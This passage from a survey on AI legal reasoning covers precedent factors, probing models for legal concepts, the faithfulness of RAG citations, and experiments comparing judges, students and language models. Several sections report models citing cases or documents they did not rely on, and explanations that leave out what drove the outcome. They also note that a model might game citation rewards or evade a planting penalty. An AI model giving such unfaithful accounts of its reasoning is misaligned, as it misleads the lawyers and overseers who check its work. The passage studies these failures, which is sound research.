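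The language model was also inconsistent. The researchers had kept a description only if a model could recover exactly the right factors from it, but when they repeated this step with relevant cases during the test, the model got the full list right only about 80% of the time. The method would also need changes before a court could use it. It treats a past case as relevant only if the new case has all of its factors, so it would exclude the glue precedent in the paint case because the paint case lacks the security measures.

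Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for factors inside language models. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether a passage contained a given factor. They used three small open models and about 7,900 short passages, nearly all written to express one of CATO's 26 factors.

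The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. This is weak evidence of legal understanding, though, because a classifier using only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect.

Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into thousands of features. A single well-chosen feature detected a factor with an average AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five features chosen at random. In the smallest model, one feature was the best indicator of two factors: that someone could reverse-engineer the product, and that the defendant had done so.

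That difference would matter in the varnish case, where the competitor used deception and can argue only that reverse engineering was possible. A model that confused the two factors might treat the competitor as having discovered the formula honestly. The high scores do not rule this out, because passages about possible reverse engineering made up only about 3% to 4% of the examples that the classifier for actual reverse engineering had to reject. In the other two models, each factor had a different best feature.

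A feature that reveals a factor may still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, researchers would have to change the feature, or swap the facts and outcome of a retrieved case, and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Ashley have not yet tried changing the feature. They plan to test their classifiers on full judgments, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts.

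### When judges change the categories

The main objection to factors is that they fix the categories before the argument starts, while judges often change them during it. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), an English court refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife maintenance because nothing showed that the couple had meant it to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the court distinguished that decision because the couple had already separated and had put their agreement in writing. Someone listing the factors for such disputes in 1920 could easily have left out separation, and a program with that list would have missed the distinction.

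Adding a factor solves that problem once a judge has identified it. A harder problem arises when a judge narrows an existing category. Suppose the competitor in the paint case never lied but let an employee keep believing it was a customer. The judge might rule that "deception" in the glue case meant telling a lie. The paint case would then contain no deception, so the glue ranking would not apply, even though the defendant has no new factor. The reason model provides no way to assess this move, because it takes the factors in each case as given.

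The reason model also takes the earlier court's reason as given. If a later court reads the glue decision as depending on deception and security measures together, the ranking becomes {disclosure} < {deception, security measures}. A court is then free to decide the paint case either way, as it was under the result model. Much of what lawyers dispute about a precedent is therefore settled before the model compares the cases.

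Factors that are either present or absent also don't show how strongly an aspect of a case favours a party, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) report that researchers came to see factors as insufficient for this reason. For example, a company that showed its formula to one supplier and a company that published it would both have the disclosure factor. Later models brought back something like HYPO's dimensions, and researchers have begun to use language models to discover new factors and estimate their strength.

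Even with an agreed list of factors, whether precedent decides a case can depend on how a model groups them. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon discusses a finding by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty that adding broader concerns like CATO's to a model that uses only the basic factors can settle some cases that were open and open some that were settled. Bench-Capon proposes using the broader concerns to explain decisions but not to determine which decisions are allowed.

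The best reply to these objections is that explicit factors make a distinction checkable. If a system distinguishes the glue case because reverse engineering was possible, a lawyer can look for evidence that it was, confirm that the glue court did not consider it, and argue about whether it should help the defendant. If the system relies only on disclosure, a program can reject the argument because the glue court already ranked deception above disclosure. Neither a statement that the cases are "materially different" nor a predictor that represents each case as an embedding allows these checks.

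This reply works better for checking decisions than for making them. A program can show that a decision is consistent with the precedents as coded, but the coding may be wrong or open to dispute. A system could reduce that risk by quoting the passage behind each factor, so that a lawyer can challenge it before the program compares the cases. Some challenges will raise the same question the judge has to decide. If Ana signed the mechanic's note without reading it, the judge must decide whether she accepted the risk of theft before anyone can identify the factors in her case.

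## Testing whether the cited cases influenced the decision

Suppose a system decides that the mechanic must pay Ana, and cites the coat decision. The case exists, supports the rule and binds her judge, but the system may have reached its answer without using it. It may have learned in training that customers usually win such disputes, chosen its answer on that basis, and then cited whichever retrieved case fitted best. This is called post-rationalization, and it makes the citation unfaithful even though it is correct.

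Whether the system relied on the coat decision matters once someone challenges that precedent. If it did, a lawyer who distinguishes the case has addressed the system's reasoning, and a ruling that overrules the case should change the answer. Otherwise, the lawyer has challenged a case that played no part in the decision, and the system will give the same answer and cite another case.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. If it remembers "Berlin" and then cites a document that agrees, it writes the same text as a model that found the answer in the document. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether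 the answer or the citation changes.

### Planting words in an uncited passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered general knowledge questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then copied a short statement from the answer, usually a few words, into a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that passage, it was probably matching words, because a few stray words give a reader no reason to trust the passage.

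When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not previously cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and added a control. In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still there.

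Their control is to ask how often the model cites the passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term, the citation rate without the planted words, is zero by design, because removing those words restores the original input. The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases after planting and in 100% without planting, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. Without the control, the first figure would look like severe post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the statement in question, planting raised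 the rate for these passages by 11 to 20 percentage points.

They also tested whether training on correct answers makes citations more faithful. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers trained from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly by rewarding right answers. The table shows the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
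|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results on Wikipedia questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. None of the agents improved significantly on the base model, and the only significant difference was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

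A reward for the final answer gives an agent no reason to cite honestly, since a wrong citation doesn't lower the reward. This also applies to the legal search agent LRAS. But Khan and Bhuyan's evidence comes from general knowledge questions rather than law, and from models with only 7 billion parameters. They also gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to search for their own. Larger models that choose their own cases might behave differently.

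Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation may also move without the model being unfaithful, since the prompt told the models to use only the passages and, after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. More importantly, the test shows how a model picks its citations, not where its answer came from. A model could read the answer in the right passage and then choose the citation by matching words. It could also answer from memory and still cite the right passage after planting. The share of moved citations is therefore only a rough guide to how many were unfaithful.

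### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much of the citing behaviour came with them:

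score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how much more likely the model is to open a citation than to end the sentence. If this value is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5, so the copied numbers restored half of the behaviour.

The decision to cite depended heavily on a matching name. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model marked the second occurrence internally, and copying the numbers at that one word could restore or break the citation. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. A 20% boost to the parts of the model involved in citing made it add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted and barely changed its answers, so citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes.

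The experiment may exaggerate how shallow the process is. The relevant documents named the subject of the question and the irrelevant ones contained unrelated facts, so matching names was a good way to tell them apart. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one small model and did not trace how it produced the answer. If legal models behave similarly, a system might cite a bicycle accident case for Ana because both files mention a bicycle.

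### Changing the outcomes of past cases

Yao and colleagues tested more directly whether past cases affect decisions. Their experiment, which produced the 39.1-point effect mentioned earlier, used requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences.

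The researchers wrote near-copies of each request. Some were weak claims, such as that of a guest who had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour. Others were strong, such as that of a guest who had no water at all. The model then decided the original request six times in each condition:

| Three past cases shown | Approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 |
| Weak claims, recorded as denied | 0 of 6 |
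| Weak claims, recorded as approved | 6 of 6 |
| Weak claims, no decision shown | 6 of 6 |
| Strong claims, no decision shown | 0 of 6 |

Changing "denied" to "approved" in the past decisions reversed the result every time. Yet the published reason for one of those approvals refers only to the policy, under which the hot water counted as a non-working amenity. Unlike an ornamental citation, the past decisions changed the outcome but did not appear in the explanation, so checking the citations would never reveal their influence.

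Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded decision | Strong past claims | Weak past claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The effect of the recorded decisions is the average of 40.0 − 6.4 and 76.7 − 32.1, or 39.1 points. The effect of the facts, taken from the middle row, is a drop in approvals of about 24 points when strong past claims replace weak ones.

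The six Claude and GPT models responded to the facts in the same direction, but only the smaller ones clearly followed the recorded decisions:

| Model | Effect of recorded approvals | Effect of stronger past claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
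| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

The effects of recorded decisions on Opus, Terra and Sol are too small to distinguish from zero. In a second version of the test, where the past cases differed from the request only on the disputed rule, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded decisions. An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. In the second version, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

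Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. The models may infer from a strong past claim what the new one lacks, which would resemble distinguishing. Or a strong past claim may raise the standard, so that weaker claims look trivial. The results don't show which is right. For DeepSeek, the effect was about 25 points whether human reviewers would have approved or denied the request.

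The effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek also depended on how similar the past cases were to the current request. It fell from 39.6 points to 6.3 when the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, so the model was not just copying whatever decision it saw.

These were consumer claims under written policies, not court cases, and the researchers had chosen requests on which DeepSeek was undecided. Because the policy was the authority, a model that ignored earlier refunds and applied the policy was arguably right, whereas a judge bound by the coat decision can't set it aside. The results for Opus and Sol therefore don't show that these models would ignore a binding precedent.

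Following past cases also does not guarantee better decisions. DeepSeek's agreement with the human reviewers rose by 20.5 points when the recorded decisions matched the reviewers' answers and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted those answers. Adding retrieved cases with correctly recorded decisions lowered agreement by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol.

### Experiments with legal material

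Few researchers have run such tests on legal decisions. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from an American judgment that cites an earlier case, and picks the earlier case's missing holding from five options. Replacing the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed between 0% and 21.7% of the answers, depending on the model.

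The names therefore had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the models don't use precedents. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the excerpt still described the legal point, which may be enough to identify the holding. The task was to identify what a precedent held, not to use it to decide a new case. Each model also had at most 24 usable examples.

They also used Strasbourg cases, asking the models whether the facts showed a violation of Article 8 (private life) and then whether the same facts showed a violation of Article 3. In one set of cases, the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time. The five models changed theirs in 21% to 53% of cases, although all but one had named the right article in every answer of the main test. Some of these failures must be ordinary mistakes, since the models were also often wrong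 about single articles.

The controls make the results harder to interpret. Rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder with no legal standing changed 10% to 52%, and for both Qwen models this had a larger effect than switching to a real article. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the law may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Switching articles also changes the legal question itself, which a change of precedent would not do.

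Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, came closer to testing the influence of precedent. They kept the facts of a simulated war crimes appeal almost fixed, replaced one real precedent with another that had the opposite rule, and found that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. Constructed cases are useful here because their design determines the legally correct result, which is often unclear in real cases, as *Silicon Formalism* (2026) argues.

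Other legal studies have removed all the precedents at once, which lowered the average scores of GLARE on Chinese cases and of *NyayaRAG* on Indian ones. These averages show that precedents help overall, but a lawyer needs to know whether the coat decision affected the answer in Ana's case.

### A test for a legal system

A test for a single decision could combine these methods. Influence functions estimate the effect of cases used in training, whereas here a researcher would change the cases the system reads and run it again. For Ana's dispute, the changes might be:

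| Change | What the system receives | Result if the coat decision was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The other retrieved cases, without the coat decision | Less support for Ana, or a different stated reason |
| Reverse | A version in which the court ruled for the tailor | A decision for the mechanic, or an attempt to distinguish |
| Replace | A binding case with the opposite rule on similar facts | A decision for the mechanic, or an attempt to distinguish |
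| Control | The same changes made to an uncited case | Little or no change |
| Reword | The coat decision in different words | Little or no change |

The controls provide a baseline:

effect of the cited case = change after altering it − average change after altering an uncited one

Suppose the system decides for Ana in 19 of 20 runs. It does so in 11 runs without the coat decision, which it cited, and in an average of 18 without an uncited case. The drop is 40 points for the cited case and 5 for an uncited one, so the effect is 35 points. Researchers could easily have missed this effect if they had run each version only once. The effect is easier to measure in outcome predictors, because they give a probability that researchers can compare directly.

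The uncited cases should be about as long as the cited one and as similar to Ana's facts. Otherwise the comparison might only show that similar cases matter more than dissimilar ones. A reversed precedent also needs new reasoning. If the judgment still contains the reasons for finding the tailor careless but rules for the tailor, the system may respond to the contradiction. Researchers should also change the names, because a model may have learned a well-known case in training and ignore the altered version.

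A system that copies the latest result would also show a large effect, so the researcher should repeat the test with a legally relevant difference, such as Ana's signed note. The system should follow the reversed precedent when the facts match, but the reversal should have less effect when there is a good reason to distinguish the precedent.

According to Wallat and colleagues, a faithful model may also keep its answer after someone alters the relevant part of a cited document, but it must then reach that answer differently, for example by using another document. The test should therefore record which cases the system cites after the change. If it still cites the coat decision for a rule that the altered version rejects, the citation is certainly wrong, and the case was probably never the reason for the answer.

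### When several precedents agree

A decision can be sound even if it would stay the same without the case it cites. Suppose the retriever also found a decision about a watch and another about a pair of shoes, each with the same rule as the coat decision. Removing any one of the three should not change the outcome, because the other two still support Ana. The same would be true for a judge who cited only the coat decision.

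In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents such as financial reports, where a chart and a sentence may give the same figure. They first hid the source that the test's creators had marked for each answer, then hid every copy of the fact they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was hidden but not when every copy was hidden. Hiding only the marked source would have wrongly suggested that those answers did not depend on the document.

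Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one source tests whether that source was necessary, and removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depended on the fact. The third question is which copy the model used, and neither test answers it. For Ana, removing all three decisions would show whether the system relied on the rule, but not whether it took the rule from the coat decision.

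Models can also answer from memory or by guessing. With every known copy hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 53% of the answers it had previously got right. A legal model may have learned a famous rule in training, so its decision could stay the same even if researchers removed every case that states the rule. Editing all the relevant cases to state the opposite rule would be more informative, because the decision would then depend on whether the model used its memory or the documents.

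Another approach is to divide the credit among the cases. A case's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the outcome when that case is added, taken over every order in which the cases could be added. If either the coat or the watch decision alone is enough for Ana to win, each gets half the credit, while removing one at a time would give both zero. The amount of computation grows quickly, since five cases have 32 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this makes the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that the method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when they all come from one search.

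### Predicting only from the selected cases

Designers can build reliance on the cited cases into the model instead of testing for it afterwards. The simplest way is to give the component that makes the decision only the selected precedents, without the facts of the new case. Interpolation works like this when λ, the predictor's own share of the answer, is zero.

If a model decides from the selected cases alone, those cases determine the result, but the model may already have made its decision while selecting them. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) shows how this can happen in models that select a few words of a text and classify it from those words alone. A selector with access to the whole text could determine the answer first, then pick the first word for a positive answer and the first two for a negative one. The classifier would only have to count the words, so its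 answer would depend entirely on the selection, but the meaning of the selected words wouldn't explain it.

A precedent retriever could do the same more plausibly. It could predict from Ana's file that she will lose, then return seven cases in which the customer lost, and the predictor would find for the mechanic. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this pattern "predict-select-predict". The risk arises when the selector is trained on the final outcome, because it can then learn which selections produce the right answer.

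One safeguard is to train the selector only for relevance. The Munich team's retriever was first trained this way, and keeping the outcome out of its later training would have lowered macro-F1 by less than half a point. However, their predictor also received the facts, so an independent retriever alone would not have forced it to use the precedents.

People can also decide a case before they select precedents for it. Chen and Zhang had participants mark which past cases should count as precedents, and defined a precedent as a past case whose circumstances support a similar decision in the new case. That definition is hard to apply without first having some view of how the new case should be decided.

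Hiding the facts also lowers accuracy and suits legal reasoning poorly. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) compared models given only an explanation with models also given the question. On a test of common sense, adding the question raised accuracy by 5% to 12%. In one example, the explanation was that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time, which is of little use without the question. Similarly, a predictor given the coat decision but not Ana's signed note cannot distinguish the two cases.

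*This Reads Like That* (2023) describes a proposal from Jacovi and Goldberg in which the model first predicts from everything, then selects its evidence and checks that the evidence alone leads to the same result. If it doesn't, the model adds evidence until it does. This order lets the prediction use all the facts, but the check shows only that the selected cases would have been enough to reach the same result. They may have had no effect on the original prediction.

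The program that Fungwacharakorn and colleagues built for credit applications still compares facts, but it has to rely on past cases because only a relevant one can overturn its default result. However, the language model that judges relevance could be biased towards cases that support the result it would have given without them. Researchers would need to test that step separately, for example by hiding the outcomes of the past cases from the model.

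### Rewarding faithful citations

Training can also reward a model for citing what it used. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built removal into the reward:

reward = log P(statement, given only the cited text) − log P(statement, given everything except the cited text)

The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the remaining text is not. Suppose the model gives "the mechanic must pay" a probability of 0.4 given only the coat decision and 0.1 given everything else. The reward for citing the coat decision is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. If the watch decision is also in the input, removing the coat decision might leave the probability at 0.45, which would lower the reward to about −0.12. Citing both decisions could raise it to about 1.61, so the reward is higher when the model cites all the cases that support a point.

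This creates an incentive to cite too much. Chuang and colleagues limited the length of citations and added extra citations to some of the worse training examples, so that the model would not learn to prefer longer citations. Their method raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on a test of long documents. But that score relies on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so it measures correctness. The method also takes more computation, because the program generates ten possible citations for each statement and calculates two probabilities for each. After further training, the model achieved most of the gain without this step.

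Rewarding citations does not seem to harm the answers much. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite their evidence. Without the faithfulness reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its F1 for answers rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635. A model can therefore stay accurate while its citations become much less faithful. The high faithfulness score may partly reflect learning to satisfy the reward's measure. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes long research answers, switching off a citation reward halfway through training raised the average score from 60.6 to 61.2, which could be chance.

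Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would need no human labels and no second model as a judge. They have not tried it, and a model might easily get around it. Their planted words always came at the end of a passage, so the model could learn to ignore the last few words and otherwise cite as before.

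The SelfCite reward and the planting penalty both train the model's citations without training the reasoning behind its answer. A model that habitually decides for Ana could still earn the SelfCite reward by citing the case that best predicts the sentence it wrote. Rewarding correct decisions on reversed precedents would train the reasoning more directly, but someone would have to write those precedents and establish the right result for each.

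Retrieval errors also do more harm when a system relies more on the cases it selects. If the search returns only the garage case, a system that must follow its selected cases will decide against Ana, whereas one that cited the case without relying on it might decide correctly.

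## How closely such systems resemble judges

Valvoda and Cotterell wanted models to select precedents because judges do. Experiments suggest that judges rely on precedent less than their written reasons imply, which makes it harder to say what a model should do to resemble a judge.

A system can resemble a judge by reaching the same outcomes, giving the same kind of reasons, or responding to the same considerations. Suppose Ana's judge orders the mechanic to pay and cites the coat decision, but would have ruled the other way if the mechanic had seemed sorry. A predictor that has learned that customers usually win matches the outcome. A language model that also cites the coat decision matches the reasons. A system would match the judge's considerations only if it responded to whether the mechanic seemed sorry, and few people would try to build such a system.

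### Two accounts of what judges do

Formalists hold that legal rules, applied to the facts, settle most cases, and that judges should follow them even when they dislike the result. Posner and Saran quote a popular version of this view from John Roberts, the US Chief Justice: "Umpires don't make the rules; they apply them." Formalists fear that judges who look beyond the rules are making law, and that similar people will then get different results from different judges.

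Legal realists, whose movement began in the early twentieth century, argue that rules are always incomplete, so judges have to make choices, and that policy, morality and personal reactions influence those choices. On this view, a written judgment often presents a choice as if the law had dictated it. Realists can also see this freedom as useful, because it lets judges avoid absurd or cruel results.

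Both accounts mix a claim about what judges do with a claim about what they should do. A formalist can accept that sympathy sways judges and consider this a fault. The difference between the accounts is also a matter of degree, since a judge can give weight to both precedent and sympathy.

### One appeal, decided by judges, students and GPT-4o

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested 31 US federal judges on an appeal adapted from a real one. An international tribunal had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Each judge received the trial judgment, the agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the statute and one earlier appeal decision,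 and had about an hour to affirm or reverse the conviction.

The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a real precedent holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which favoured affirming the conviction. The others received a real precedent that required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

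Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Posner and Saran, using corrected data, put the difference at 35 percentage points. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

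Posner and Saran ran the same appeal 25 times with GPT-4o in each of the four conditions. The differences they report between the groups imply roughly these shares of convictions affirmed:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
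| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to sympathy, so its decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But it usually upheld the conviction even when the precedent favoured reversing. Its affirmance rate fell from 98% when the precedent favoured affirming to 76% when it favoured reversing. The students' rate fell further, from about 92% to 60%. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards affirming, since most real appeals fail.

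Oddly, the judges affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more than twice as often when the precedent favoured reversing it. The 31 judges were spread over four groups, so a few votes could have produced this result. Posner and Saran also concede that sympathy may have been legally relevant, because a judge could treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intent.

The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge who disregarded it broke no rule. The experiment can't show how often judges would ignore a binding one.

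The experiment also doesn't show how well a model would select precedents, because the researchers supplied the precedent and tested whether the model applied it. GPT-4o worked from summaries it had written earlier instead of the full texts. The trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words and the precedent about 37,000, too much for the model to process alongside the other documents.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

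Everyone in the experiment also wrote a short explanation. Posner and Saran counted how many mentioned each kind of reason:

| Mentioned | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |

Part of the difference comes from length, since GPT-4o wrote 145 words on average and the judges wrote 93. GPT-4o and the judges mentioned precedent about equally often per word. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

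Sympathy for the defendant was the only factor that measurably affected the judges, but none of them mentioned it, and their written reasons made them look like formalists.

The reasons GPT-4o gave could be misleading too. In another version of the test, Posner and Saran told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and instructed it to do the same. Sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The model nevertheless cited precedent in 89% of its explanations, much as models in citation tests cite sources they did not draw their answers from.

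Valvoda and Cotterell's weak correlations show that their models departed from the reasons judges stated. But judges can also have unstated reasons, so the models and the judges may still have responded to the same considerations.

A model that learns from published judgments also learns the reasons judges give in them. Posner and Saran call this the "official story" of judging, and suggest that it explains why their other instructions had so little effect. When they told GPT-4o to decide the sympathetic defendant's case as a legal realist, with a precedent that favoured affirming, it affirmed every time. It used policy arguments to defend the precedent instead of considering whether to depart from it. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would affirm, whichever defendant and precedent it had been given.

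How sympathetic the defendant was had a significant effect only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's ruling in the role of a legal scholar. Posner and Saran consider this a step closer to the judges' behavior. But they also report that the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges were harder on the unsympathetic one.

### Judges in seven countries

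A larger experiment also found that precedent had little effect on judges. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They varied the precedent, the defendant and a suggested sentence length. Precedent had a "barely detectable" effect, which they estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's legally irrelevant traits and the suggested sentence.

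Judges from common law countries did not follow the precedent more often than judges from civil law countries did. This fits Wildhaber's view that people exaggerate the contrast between the two traditions. But the judges were again free to reject the precedent, and a judge in India or the United States might treat a binding decision quite differently.

The computers also logged which documents the judges opened. A talk on the project, *The ICTY Experiment*, reported no pattern by nationality in the logs and said that only the written reasons fitted the clichés about each country. The published article is more cautious and reports differences between countries in both the reasons and the use of documents. Even so, a model trained on French judgments and one trained on American judgments might learn different styles of explanation for decisions that judges reach in much the same way.

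### Newer models follow the law more closely

Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with several newer models and at different randomness settings. Twelve of the fourteen repetitions produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1.

Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but it still differed substantially from the students. Its affirmance rates differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by 58 to 60. A model that always ruled as the precedent favoured would differ from the judges by about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent almost every time. GPT-4o, the older and less consistent model, differed from the judges by only 21 points.

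Four of the eight repetitions in which a model read the full documents showed an effect of sympathy, one of them in the opposite direction from the judges. Posner and Saran think that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the relevant details, but this is doubtful because the details about character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Because a war crimes appeal is unusual, Posner and Saran also used a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*. They took it from *Law Matters* (2022), in which Klerman and Spamann had given it to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers pain, disfigurement and similar harm valued at $750,000, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit. If the court sits in Wyoming, a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota,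 a looser standard selects the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.

The judges chose the law that the researchers considered correct in 52% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. GPT-4.1 chose it in 50% of runs, because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, even in Wyoming, where the rule called for the other state's law. Sympathy for one side had no detectable effect on the judges or on any of the models.

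The judges applied the limit on damages in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. They also question whether the judges were wrong. South Dakota's standard requires courts to weigh several connections, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If the standard allows both answers, the 52% figure understates how often the judges followed the law. GPT-5's perfect score would then partly measure how uniformly it applies one reading of the standard.

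Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar rigidity in about 50,000 decisions on six short scenarios. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice, while the humans balanced the two.

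Precedents had little effect on the models in this study but did affect the humans, the opposite of the war crimes results. One possible explanation is that a precedent adds nothing when it repeats a clear rule the model already applies, whereas the war crimes precedents settled a disputed point. If so, retrieval will change a model's decisions mainly where the rule is uncertain.

### Which judge to resemble

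Judges also differ from each other. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained models to predict whether French appeal courts would place a child with the mother, the father or both. A model trained on many judges reached an F1 of 82.63. Some models trained on one judge's past rulings scored higher on that judge's cases, up to 92.85, despite having far fewer training examples. They did not predict other judges' rulings well.

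Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism. However, the top score is not typical, and Zambrano chose custody disputes because French law gives judges unusual freedom in them. A judge's cases may also share local features unrelated to the judge. Still, a system trained on many judges' decisions may learn an average that matches no individual judge closely.

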